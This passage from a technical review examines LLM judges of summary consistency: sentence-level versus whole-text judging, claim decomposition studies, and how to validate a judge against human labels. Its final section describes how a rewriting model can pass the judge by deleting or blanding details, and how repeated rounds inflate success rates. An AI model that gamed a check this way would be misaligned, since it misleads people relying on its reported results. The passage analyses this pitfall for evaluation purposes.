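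These results are evidence against units smaller than a sentence, at least for a capable judge that is given the document. They don't test DCR's step from a whole text to sentences. Song and colleagues' FineSurE, which labels every sentence, had almost the same correlation with human judgments on FRANK as G-Eval, which rates the whole text. Zhang's comparison of four designs also found no general advantage to splitting the candidate. Splitting helped with false answers but hurt with incomplete ones.

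### Weak checkers gain more than strong ones

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why some studies find that splitting helps and others don't. They used four datasets. WiCE has single claims from Wikipedia, and ClaimDecomp has single claims from political fact-checks. FELM has short chatbot answers, and BingChat has longer ones, averaging 352 tokens.

Hu and colleagues checked each text whole, and then again after splitting it with each of three published prompts. For each piece, they searched Wikipedia or Google for evidence, and a checker scored how well the evidence supported the piece. They combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent:

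| Checker and dataset | Unsplit | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, WiCE | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| AlignScore, ClaimDecomp | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| AlignScore, FELM | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| AlignScore, BingChat | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B, WiCE | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B, ClaimDecomp | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
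| MiniCheck-7B, FELM | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B, BingChat | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ClaimDecomp | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FELM | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BingChat | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting helped AlignScore, the weakest checker, in 11 of 12 comparisons. It helped MiniCheck-7B in only three of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in three of nine. AlignScore had a lot of room to improve, since its scores on unsplit texts were barely better than guessing. On BingChat, it accepted fewer than 1% of the supported answers when it checked them whole. Glover and colleagues mention several studies of summaries in which splitting texts into sentences also helped older entailment models.

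Very fine splitting can leave a checker barely able to tell supported answers from unsupported ones. The FActScore prompt split each BingChat answer into 58 facts on average. When checking those facts, MiniCheck-7B accepted 87% of the supported answers but also 86% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted 17% of the supported answers and 18% of the unsupported ones. The harmonic mean is probably one reason GPT-4o-mini rejected so many answers, because a single very low score can make an answer fail. With 57 facts at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.37, so the answer fails.

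### Bad splits

Hu and colleagues also examined cases where the checker was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. Some splits dropped the point of the claim. One piece of a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine was "Other countries have proved something". Another text claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The model that split it wrote that they did not, which turned a false claim into true ones.

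FActScore's prompt is meant to produce the smallest possible facts and often split text too far, while VeriScore's is meant to produce facts that can be checked and often left out context. When Hu and colleagues had a model review and correct the splits, results improved on all three datasets they tried, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The largest gain was for FActScore's splits on FELM, from 57.9% to 67.0%.

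After this correction, the splits from both prompts did better than the unsplit text on all three datasets, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. These gains are small for datasets of 184 to 400 texts, but they suggest that much of the harm comes from bad splits rather than from splitting itself. The reviewing model could also leave a text unsplit. Programs that split text into sentences avoid most of these mistakes because they don't rewrite the text.

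### A simple model of the trade-off

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The original text has complexity kₒ, and its pieces have a lower average complexity k_d. Splitting improves the result if

A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r) > A(kₒ) × (1 − e_r)

where E_d is the error rate from splitting, e_r is the error rate from one search for evidence, and E_r is the accumulated error from searching separately for every piece.

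Suppose, using invented figures, that e_r is 0.05 and the two kinds of error after splitting leave a factor of 0.85. A weak checker that improves from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on pieces rises from 0.57 to 0.68 overall. A strong checker that improves from 0.85 to 0.90 falls from 0.81 to 0.77 overall. Both checkers do better on the pieces, but only the weak one gains enough to make up for the extra errors.

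Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so the formula is an explanation that fits their results, but they did not test it directly. It also leaves out how mistakes accumulate when every piece has to pass. Still, it suggests that splitting suits sentence-level consistency checks, because a fixed reference requires no search, which makes both search terms zero, and splitting at full stops introduces few errors.

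### How many pieces

To test the trade-off in more detail, Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts of one to nine single-sentence claims from BingChat. They had GPT-4o divide each text into an exact number of pieces, from two to nine, and compared the results with those for the unsplit text. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | Best result with splitting | Nine pieces |
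|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 (two pieces) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 (three pieces) | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four pieces) | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 (three pieces) | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six pieces) | 0.62 |

This is the best evidence here for judging about a sentence at a time. Splitting a single sentence only made results worse, while splitting a five-sentence text raised F1 by 0.11. The best number of pieces was never clearly higher than the number of sentences, and for long texts it was lower, so groups of two or three sentences may work as well as single ones.

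In a fact-checking system that searches for evidence, though, an unsplit text also has to serve as the search query. Nine sentences on different points make a poor query, so some of the gain from splitting may come from better search results rather than better judgment. That part of the gain disappears if the reference is fixed. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims that involve numbers, found that splitting helped most with claims whose evidence conflicts, and attributes this to finding better evidence for partly correct claims. *MiniCheck* also notes that splitting may be necessary for finding evidence but not for checking a claim against it.

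Some evidence suggests that sentence-level judging helps with long texts even when the source is fixed. Slator's *Large Language Models Struggle to Evaluate Long AI Translations, Amazon Finds* describes work by Domhan and Zhu on models that judge translations. The length of a text biased the judges and made them worse at ranking translation systems. Domhan and Zhu then gave the judge the full source and translation but told it to evaluate one sentence at a time, which largely removed the bias. Training the judge on the task also worked. The sentence-by-sentence prompt is close to the compromise described earlier, in which the judge sees the whole candidate and rules on one marked sentence, although Domhan and Zhu tested it on translation quality rather than consistency.

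### Matching evidence to each part

For splitting to help, the judge may also need to know which evidence belongs to which part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 rumours from Twitter, which they broke into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label.

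The model Qwen3-14B had to decide whether each rumour as a whole was true or false. The table shows its macro F1 with different kinds of help:

| What the model received | All evidence | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour, unsplit | 0.564 | – |
| Sub-claims without verdicts | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with Qwen3-14B's own verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |

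For split rumours, "all evidence" means that the prompt repeated the full set of articles after every sub-claim. The only clear gain over the unsplit rumour came from combining matched evidence with human verdicts on the sub-claims. An automatic system would not have those verdicts, which already supply most of the answer. With matched evidence but no verdicts, macro F1 was lower than for the unsplit rumour, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher (0.622 against 0.607). With the model's own verdicts, macro F1 was 0.596, but the gain over the unsplit rumour was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.036).

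The worst result, 0.434, came from the set-up closest to DCR's, in which a model judges each part against all the evidence and then combines the verdicts. Qwen3-14B's verdicts on the parts were unreliable, with a macro F1 of only 0.569 on single sub-claims, and its mistakes carried over into the final decision. Judging a summary sentence against one article is easier, so this problem should be smaller for sentence-level judges, but it is still worth checking their accuracy on single sentences before trusting the combined score.

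Akhter and colleagues also found that the kind of mistake matters. Their second model, a graph neural network, answered "unverified" for 35% of the sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B. It was less accurate on single sub-claims, with a macro F1 of 0.458, and found only 4% of the false ones. Yet with matched evidence, its verdicts led to almost the same result for whole rumours as Qwen3-14B's, 0.584. A judge that answers "unverified" in unclear cases may harm the combined verdict less than one that guesses, though it will also miss errors.

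Splitting did not help on two other datasets, which had no human verdicts or matched evidence. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and has several sources per claim, macro F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Matching the unit to the judge

The best size of unit also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measured how confident different checkers were about claims that contained one, two, four or more facts. They defined confidence as the absolute difference between the probabilities a checker gives to "true" and "false". With search results as evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, an older Llama 7B about pairs, and a small T5 model, trained for fact-checking, about groups of four.

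Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to set the size of the claims being checked. At each step, it either splits a claim in two or leaves it alone, and its reward is the change in the checker's confidence. On claims from the search engine Perplexity, accuracy was on average 0.12 higher than with existing splitting prompts.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Lu and colleagues compared their method with other ways of splitting claims, not with leaving them whole. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, their method was more confident but less accurate than all the others, so rewarding confidence can evidently increase it without improving accuracy. With search results as evidence, the method's accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for the others.

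The comparison methods may also have been poor on the Perplexity claims. Several have the same accuracy on four-fact claims, 0.392, probably because the checker rejected every claim. If so, accepting every claim would have scored 0.608, which is better than the trained method in two of its three settings. The finding that different checkers work best with different units is more useful than the size of the reported gain.

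Work in 2026 has continued to improve the splitting step. The trained splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* still sometimes leaves a statement with several parts in one piece, and the checker accepts it on evidence for only some of those parts. According to the paper, better splitting also can't make up for poor search results or a poor checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses fixed limits to prevent excessive splitting, instead of training a model to decide when to stop.

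None of this gives much reason to expect that splitting alone will bring a strong judge closer to human ratings when the text is short and the reference is fixed. Splitting is more likely to help when the candidate text is long, the judge is weak or small, or the system has to search for its evidence. Even then, units smaller than a sentence are usually unnecessary.

### Reasons to split without better agreement

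Sentence verdicts may be worth having even if the overall score is no better, because they show where the errors are. *MiniCheck* makes this point about its own models, which give a verdict without an explanation. Checking each fact separately would at least narrow down the error, though the paper's main advice is not to split text to improve accuracy.

DCR includes a step that puts the located errors to use. Its Reason-Assisted Improver is a model that receives the reference, the candidate's sentences and the judge's reasons, and rewrites the sentences that failed. The judge then checks the new version. Cui and colleagues ran this step with reasons from both the sentence-level and the whole-text prompt:

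| Dataset | Sentence-level: flagged, then corrected | Whole-text: flagged, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 286, 248 | 209, 198 |
| QAGS-CNN | 111, 89 | 68, 64 |
| QAGS-XSUM | 86, 84 | 90, 82 |

Sentence-level judging led to 25% more corrections on SummEval and 39% more on QAGS-CNN, because it flagged more summaries to begin with. But whole-text reasons were also good enough for rewriting. On SummEval, the rewriting step corrected 95% of the summaries that the whole-text prompt had flagged and 87% of those that the sentence-level prompt had flagged. (For QAGS-CNN, the paper gives a sentence-level rate of 88.29%, which would be 98 of 111 and not the 89 in its table.)

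"Corrected" here means that the judge, not a person, accepted the new version. If the judge had wrongly failed a sentence, the rewrite may have replaced a correct statement with a blander one. A rewrite can also pass by dropping the disputed detail, since the check allows omissions. Nearly every summary passed after two rounds of rewriting, which shows that the rewriting model can produce text the judge accepts, but the summaries may still contain errors.

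A judge can also locate errors without splitting the text. In Sreekar and colleagues' AXCEL, for example, the judge is given the whole text and prompted to quote every unsupported phrase. However, the resulting list contains only what the judge flagged. Verdicts on every sentence also show which sentences the judge marked as supported, so a reader can find errors it missed and a researcher can compare each verdict with a human label.

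How much extra computation such a list takes depends on how the judge produces it. If the judge writes all the verdicts in one call, as in DCR, the extra computation comes mostly from the longer output. That seems reasonable whenever someone will read the verdicts or correct the text. For ranking thousands of summaries that nobody will read, a whole-text rating takes less computation and may agree with human ratings just as well.

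Flagging specific sentences is less useful when many of the flags are false alarms. In the UniSumEval results, about three in four of FineSurE's warnings were wrong according to the human labels, so an editor following them up would mostly be checking sound sentences. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether giving reasons for each part of a claim helps journalists and other fact-checkers find missing evidence or only gives them more to read.

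## Testing a judge on your own human-labelled sample

A judge's agreement with people varies so much with the model, the prompt and the kind of text that published figures are a poor guide to its performance on new material. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore recommend checking an LLM judge against human labels for the specific task before using it. For a consistency judge, this takes a few hundred texts and two or three careful readers.

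### Collecting the labels

1. Draw texts at random from the material that the judge will check in practice.
2. Write down the labelling rule and try it out on a few dozen texts.
3. Have at least two people label every sentence, and then each text as a whole, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's.
4. Measure how well they agree, and only then settle their disagreements.
5. Set part of the sample aside. Use the rest to choose the model, prompt and cut-off, then freeze all three.
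6. Run the judge on the texts set aside and report how well it agrees with people, with an interval for each figure.

A public benchmark can't replace your own human-labelled sample, because its texts and mix of errors probably differ from yours. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) also warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that some models may have seen popular datasets such as SummEval during training.

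The labelling rule has to specify in advance whether an omission counts as an error, whether a true but unsupported fact fails, how far a writer may round a number, and how to label sentences that make no claim. Annotators also need practice. Han and colleagues gave theirs examples with agreed answers and then a pilot of 350 tasks, and required 80% accuracy before the actual labelling began.

Sentence labels show whether the judge failed a summary because of the right sentence. They can also be used to check the human labellers. If one unsupported sentence is supposed to fail the whole text, a program can work out each text's label from its sentence labels and compare it with the label the person gave. Frequent mismatches mean that people are passing texts despite isolated errors, as in some public benchmarks.

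With a hosted model, freezing means recording the exact version, because companies can retrain or retire a model at any time, and a new version has to be tested again. If someone changes the prompt after looking at the final results, the texts set aside have become part of the tuning, so the revised judge has to be tested on new texts.

### A worked example

Suppose people mark 180 of 200 summaries consistent and 20 inconsistent, and the judge gives these verdicts:

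| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Consistent | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The judge is right on 176 of the 200 summaries, so its accuracy is 88%. A judge that always answered "consistent" would score 90%. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. The judge catches 70% of the inconsistent summaries and passes 90% of the consistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for always answering "consistent".

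The two sets of labels would match by chance on 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2% of summaries, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.47. Only 14 of the 32 flags (44%) are right.

Whether this is good enough depends on how the judge is used. An editor who reads only the 32 flagged summaries will find 14 of the 20 bad ones, a decent result for reading a sixth of the material. If the judge filtered summaries without human review, it would block 18 good ones and let six bad ones through.

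All these figures are uncertain, and the most important one is the least certain. These are 95% intervals by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions:

| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries caught | 70% | 48–85% |
| Consistent summaries wrongly flagged | 10% | 6–15% |
| Flags that are right | 44% | 28–61% |

The first interval is wide because the sample has only 20 inconsistent summaries. With 100, it would shrink to 60–78%, but finding that many at this error rate means labelling about 1,000 summaries. Intervals for sentence-level figures should come from repeatedly resampling whole summaries, because sentences from the same summary tend to be right or wrong together.

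Labelling mainly the texts that the judge flags measures how many flags are right but shows little about the errors it misses. Suppose the judge flags 320 of 2,000 summaries, and people check 100 of those and 100 of the rest. They find 44 inconsistent summaries in the first group and four in the second. Across all 2,000, that implies about 141 inconsistent summaries flagged and 67 missed, so the judge seems to catch 68% of them. But the 95% confidence interval for four in 100 runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, and that uncertainty alone puts the share caught between 46% and 84%. Extra labelling should therefore go to the texts that the judge passed.

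The mix of texts matters too. Here is the same judge, with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, on three kinds of material:

| Share inconsistent | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Correlation | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.6% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 43.8% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 87.5% |

A sample in which half the texts contain errors makes the judge look far more useful than it will be if errors are rare in practice. This is the main reason to sample from the kind of texts the judge will check, or at least to recalculate the results for the expected error rate.

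### Skewed ratings and ties

The correlation in the table falls from 0.61 to 0.27 although the judge hasn't changed. When nearly every text is consistent, false alarms outnumber correct flags even if the judge rarely flags a consistent text, and they lower the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels.

Graded ratings have the same problem. Suppose two people each give 96 of 100 summaries a 5 and the other four a 4, but no summary gets a 4 from both. They give the same rating to 92 summaries, yet their correlation is −0.04. Calderon and colleagues use a similar example to show that correlation can be low even when raters mostly agree. SummEval's consistency ratings are heavily skewed in this way, with 89% of its summaries having a majority rating of 5.

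Different versions of Kendall's τ treat ties differently, so a report has to name the one it uses. In the worked example, τ-b is 0.49. The simplest version, τ-a, divides by all the pairs, including the many that are tied, and gives 0.11 for the same verdicts. Even a perfect judge would reach only 0.18 on τ-a.

An article's correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero) if all its summaries have the same human rating or the same judge score. Identical judge scores are common with sentence-level judges because so many summaries score 1.0. If each SummEval summary had an independent 81.6% chance of full marks from all three experts, about four of the 100 articles would have all 16 summaries rated perfect. The real number is probably higher because some articles are easier to summarize.

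SciPy, a Python library many researchers use to compute these coefficients, returns "not a number" in such cases. Pandas, a library for handling tables, leaves these values out of an average by default, so an article can disappear from the results without anyone deciding to exclude it. Cui and colleagues don't specify how they treated such articles.

How articles with no valid correlation are treated can change the result more than the choice of judge does. Suppose 30 of 100 articles have no valid correlation and the other 70 average 0.60. Leaving out the 30 gives 0.60, counting them as 0 gives 0.42, and counting them as 1 gives 0.72. Leaving them out also hides mistakes. If all 16 summaries of an article are sound and the judge flags five of them, those five false alarms don't affect the average. A report should include the number of articles left out, along with the catch rate and false-alarm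 rate over all the texts.

### The limit set by human agreement

A judge's score also depends on how good the human labels are. Suppose each person labels 90% of summaries correctly and people make their mistakes independently:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people with each other | 82% |
| A perfect judge with one person | 90% |
| A perfect judge with the majority of three people | 97% |
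| A judge as accurate as one person, with the majority of three | 88% |

A judge that agrees with the majority 88% of the time is therefore as good as a person here, and no judge could be expected to exceed 97%. Correlations have a similar upper limit. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.50 and their errors are independent, a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.71 with one person's ratings and 0.87 with the average of three people's.

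A judge's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about accuracy against a majority vote, since even a human annotator would not match the majority every time. The simplest remedy is to compare one person's labels with everyone else's, then compare the judge's labels with those same people's labels.

Low human agreement is also a reason to recheck the labelling rule. If people can't agree whether "about 25" is consistent with "23", a judge's verdict on such cases can't be right or wrong until someone decides how to label them. Labels can still be wrong when agreement is high, because people can share a mistake. Bavaresco and colleagues note that judges and people may also appear to agree because they have similar biases. No measure of agreement can detect these shared mistakes or biases, so someone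 has to reread a sample of the sources.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues developed the comparison with a left-out person into a statistical test, which they call the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. They recommend at least three people, because two can't show a consensus, and 50 to 100 labelled texts are enough in most cases. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person. For each text, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the left-out person matches them.
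2. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for each person, and correct for having run several tests.
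5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose two people mark a summary consistent, a third marks it inconsistent, and the judge marks it consistent. If we leave out the third person, the judge matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. If we leave out the first person, the remaining two disagree, so the judge and the first person each match one of them and tie.

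As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. If an expert's share is 0.90, a judge with a share of 0.75 can still pass, because the threshold is 0.90 − 0.2 = 0.70. A judge that passes may therefore be less accurate than the expert, but good enough given how much less it costs. In tests on ten datasets, almost every judge passed when ε was above 0.3 and almost none did when it was below 0.05, so it's important to choose ε before seeing the results.

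SummEval's experts gave most summaries a 5 for consistency, which let a weak judge pass while a better one failed. Of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested on these ratings, only Mistral 7B passed, a small open model whose scores had a Pearson correlation of just 0.10 with the experts'. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.62 but didn't win against any of the three experts. Mistral gave 97% of summaries a 5, much as the experts did. GPT-4o gave a 5 to only 34% and a 4 to 44%, so it often missed the exact rating even though it was far better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would also pass.

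Their solution is to weight each text by the inverse of how common its label is. In the worked example, each consistent summary would have a weight of 200/180, or 1.1, and each inconsistent one a weight of 200/20, or 10, so that both groups count equally. A judge that always answers "consistent" is then wrong on half of the total weight. The result is less precise, however, because half of it now depends on only 20 summaries. Under Calderon and colleagues' formula for the effective sample size, the 200 weighted summaries are equivalent to only about 72 unweighted ones.

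Adding labelled examples to the prompt also helps a judge use the scale as people do. With four examples, GPT-4o gave 66% of the summaries a 5. These examples have to come from the part of the sample used for tuning.

The alt-test needs a reasonable number of texts from each person, at least 30 for its usual statistics. This rules out projects in which many people label a few texts each. AltRA-Test is designed for those, since it doesn't use the annotators' identities. It works as follows:

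1. Draw a random sample of the texts, allowing repeats, and take three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three with the judge's label.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).

If the human alpha is 0.60, the largest acceptable fall is 0.04. Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge that always gives the most common answer is less likely to pass this test. For example, if three people agree perfectly and mark 10% of summaries inconsistent, replacing one of the three labels on each summary with "consistent" lowers alpha from 1 to 0.46.

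In simulations with 200 texts, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. About 100 texts are often enough, but yes-or-no labels require more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass once agreement falls below 0.1.

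They also tried the test on 20 real datasets with 18 models, including several from 2026. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Recent models differed in how well they agreed with human raters on SummEval, where the human alpha was 0.60. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54.

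Neither test replaces the table of catches and misses, because a judge can be a fair substitute for a person and still miss too many errors for a hospital to rely on it.

### Repeatability

A quicker test is to run the judge several times on the same texts and see whether the scores change. This is a useful check of repeatability, but a judge that always answers "consistent" would pass it, even when the text is inconsistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (September 2026) found that the more repeatable of two judges agreed less with people.

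Tiwari had GPT-2, a small, old model, write 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two open models scored each answer three times. The scores measured general quality, not consistency with a source.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145–0.405) | 0.340 (0.178–0.491) |
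| Average error in points (95% interval) | 27.71 (25.67–29.89) | 18.64 (16.96–20.45) |
| Average score minus people's | +23.04 | +9.54 |

The intervals for the correlations overlap a lot, so they don't show which judge ranks answers better. The average errors clearly differ, with LLaMA's nine points larger than Qwen's, mostly because LLaMA scored answers too high, and it did so almost every time. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because Tiwari resampled the 300 answers as if they were independent, although each question had three answers.

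The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain these results. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's scores did with the people's. Agreement between judges is therefore no better than repeatability as a substitute for human labels.

### Checking corrections

A judge that has passed its test can still give misleading results if it is also used to check whether corrections have worked. In DCR, the judge that flagged a summary also checks the version rewritten by the Reason-Assisted Improver (RAI).

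By that measure, Cui and colleagues report that one round fixed between 86.7% and 97.7% of the flagged summaries, depending on the dataset. The 88.29% rate for QAGS-CNN is probably a mistake, although they repeat it in the conference version. The count of 89 out of 111, or 80.2%, fits their statement in the preprint that sentence-level judging led to 39.05% more corrections on that dataset than whole-text judging.

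Even a correct rate would show only how often the judge accepts the rewriting model's work. If the rewriting model revises the 32 flagged summaries in the worked example and the judge accepts 30 of them, the reported success rate is 94%, and the judge now passes 198 of the 200 summaries. But the six bad summaries it missed are unchanged, and 18 of the 32 it flagged had nothing wrong with them before they were rewritten. Nobody has checked how many of the other 14 are now correct.

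Repeated rounds of judging and rewriting raise the measured success rate whether or not the text improves. If rewriting never fixed anything and the judge passed 30% of bad summaries, with independent errors each round, it would accept 30% of them after one round, 51% after two and 66% after three. Cui and colleagues report a consistency rate of nearly 100% after two rounds, which is too high for this effect alone to explain, but some of the gain could come from giving the judge more chances to make a mistake.

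The Usain Bolt example shows how an error can pass from the judge to the rewriting model. In its first explanation, the judge wrote "The General Secretary is Garth Gayle" without specifying that he holds that post at the Jamaican athletics association, not the IAAF/BTC. The first rewrite then gave him the IAAF/BTC post and attributed a remark of Bolt's to him. The judge flagged only the misattributed remark. The second rewrite removed the wrong organization only by luck, because it left Gayle out.

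Deleting content is the easiest way to pass a check that allows omissions. The summary about Merson and Townsend scored 0.2 because only one of its five sentences passed. Deleting the other four would raise the score to 1.0 but leave a summary that says only that Merson had another dig at Townsend. RAI's prompt asks for rewrites rather than deletions, but a rewritten sentence can also lose details without lowering the score.

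People should therefore compare a sample of original and corrected texts without knowing which is which. The sample should include texts that the judge flagged by mistake, since correcting those can do the most harm. For each pair, the readers count the errors removed, the errors added and the supported facts lost. If there are too many texts for this, a judge from another developer can do a first pass, which includes checking whether each corrected text still contains the supported facts from the original. This second judge may make some of the same mistakes as the first, so people still need to read a random sample of the corrections it accepts.
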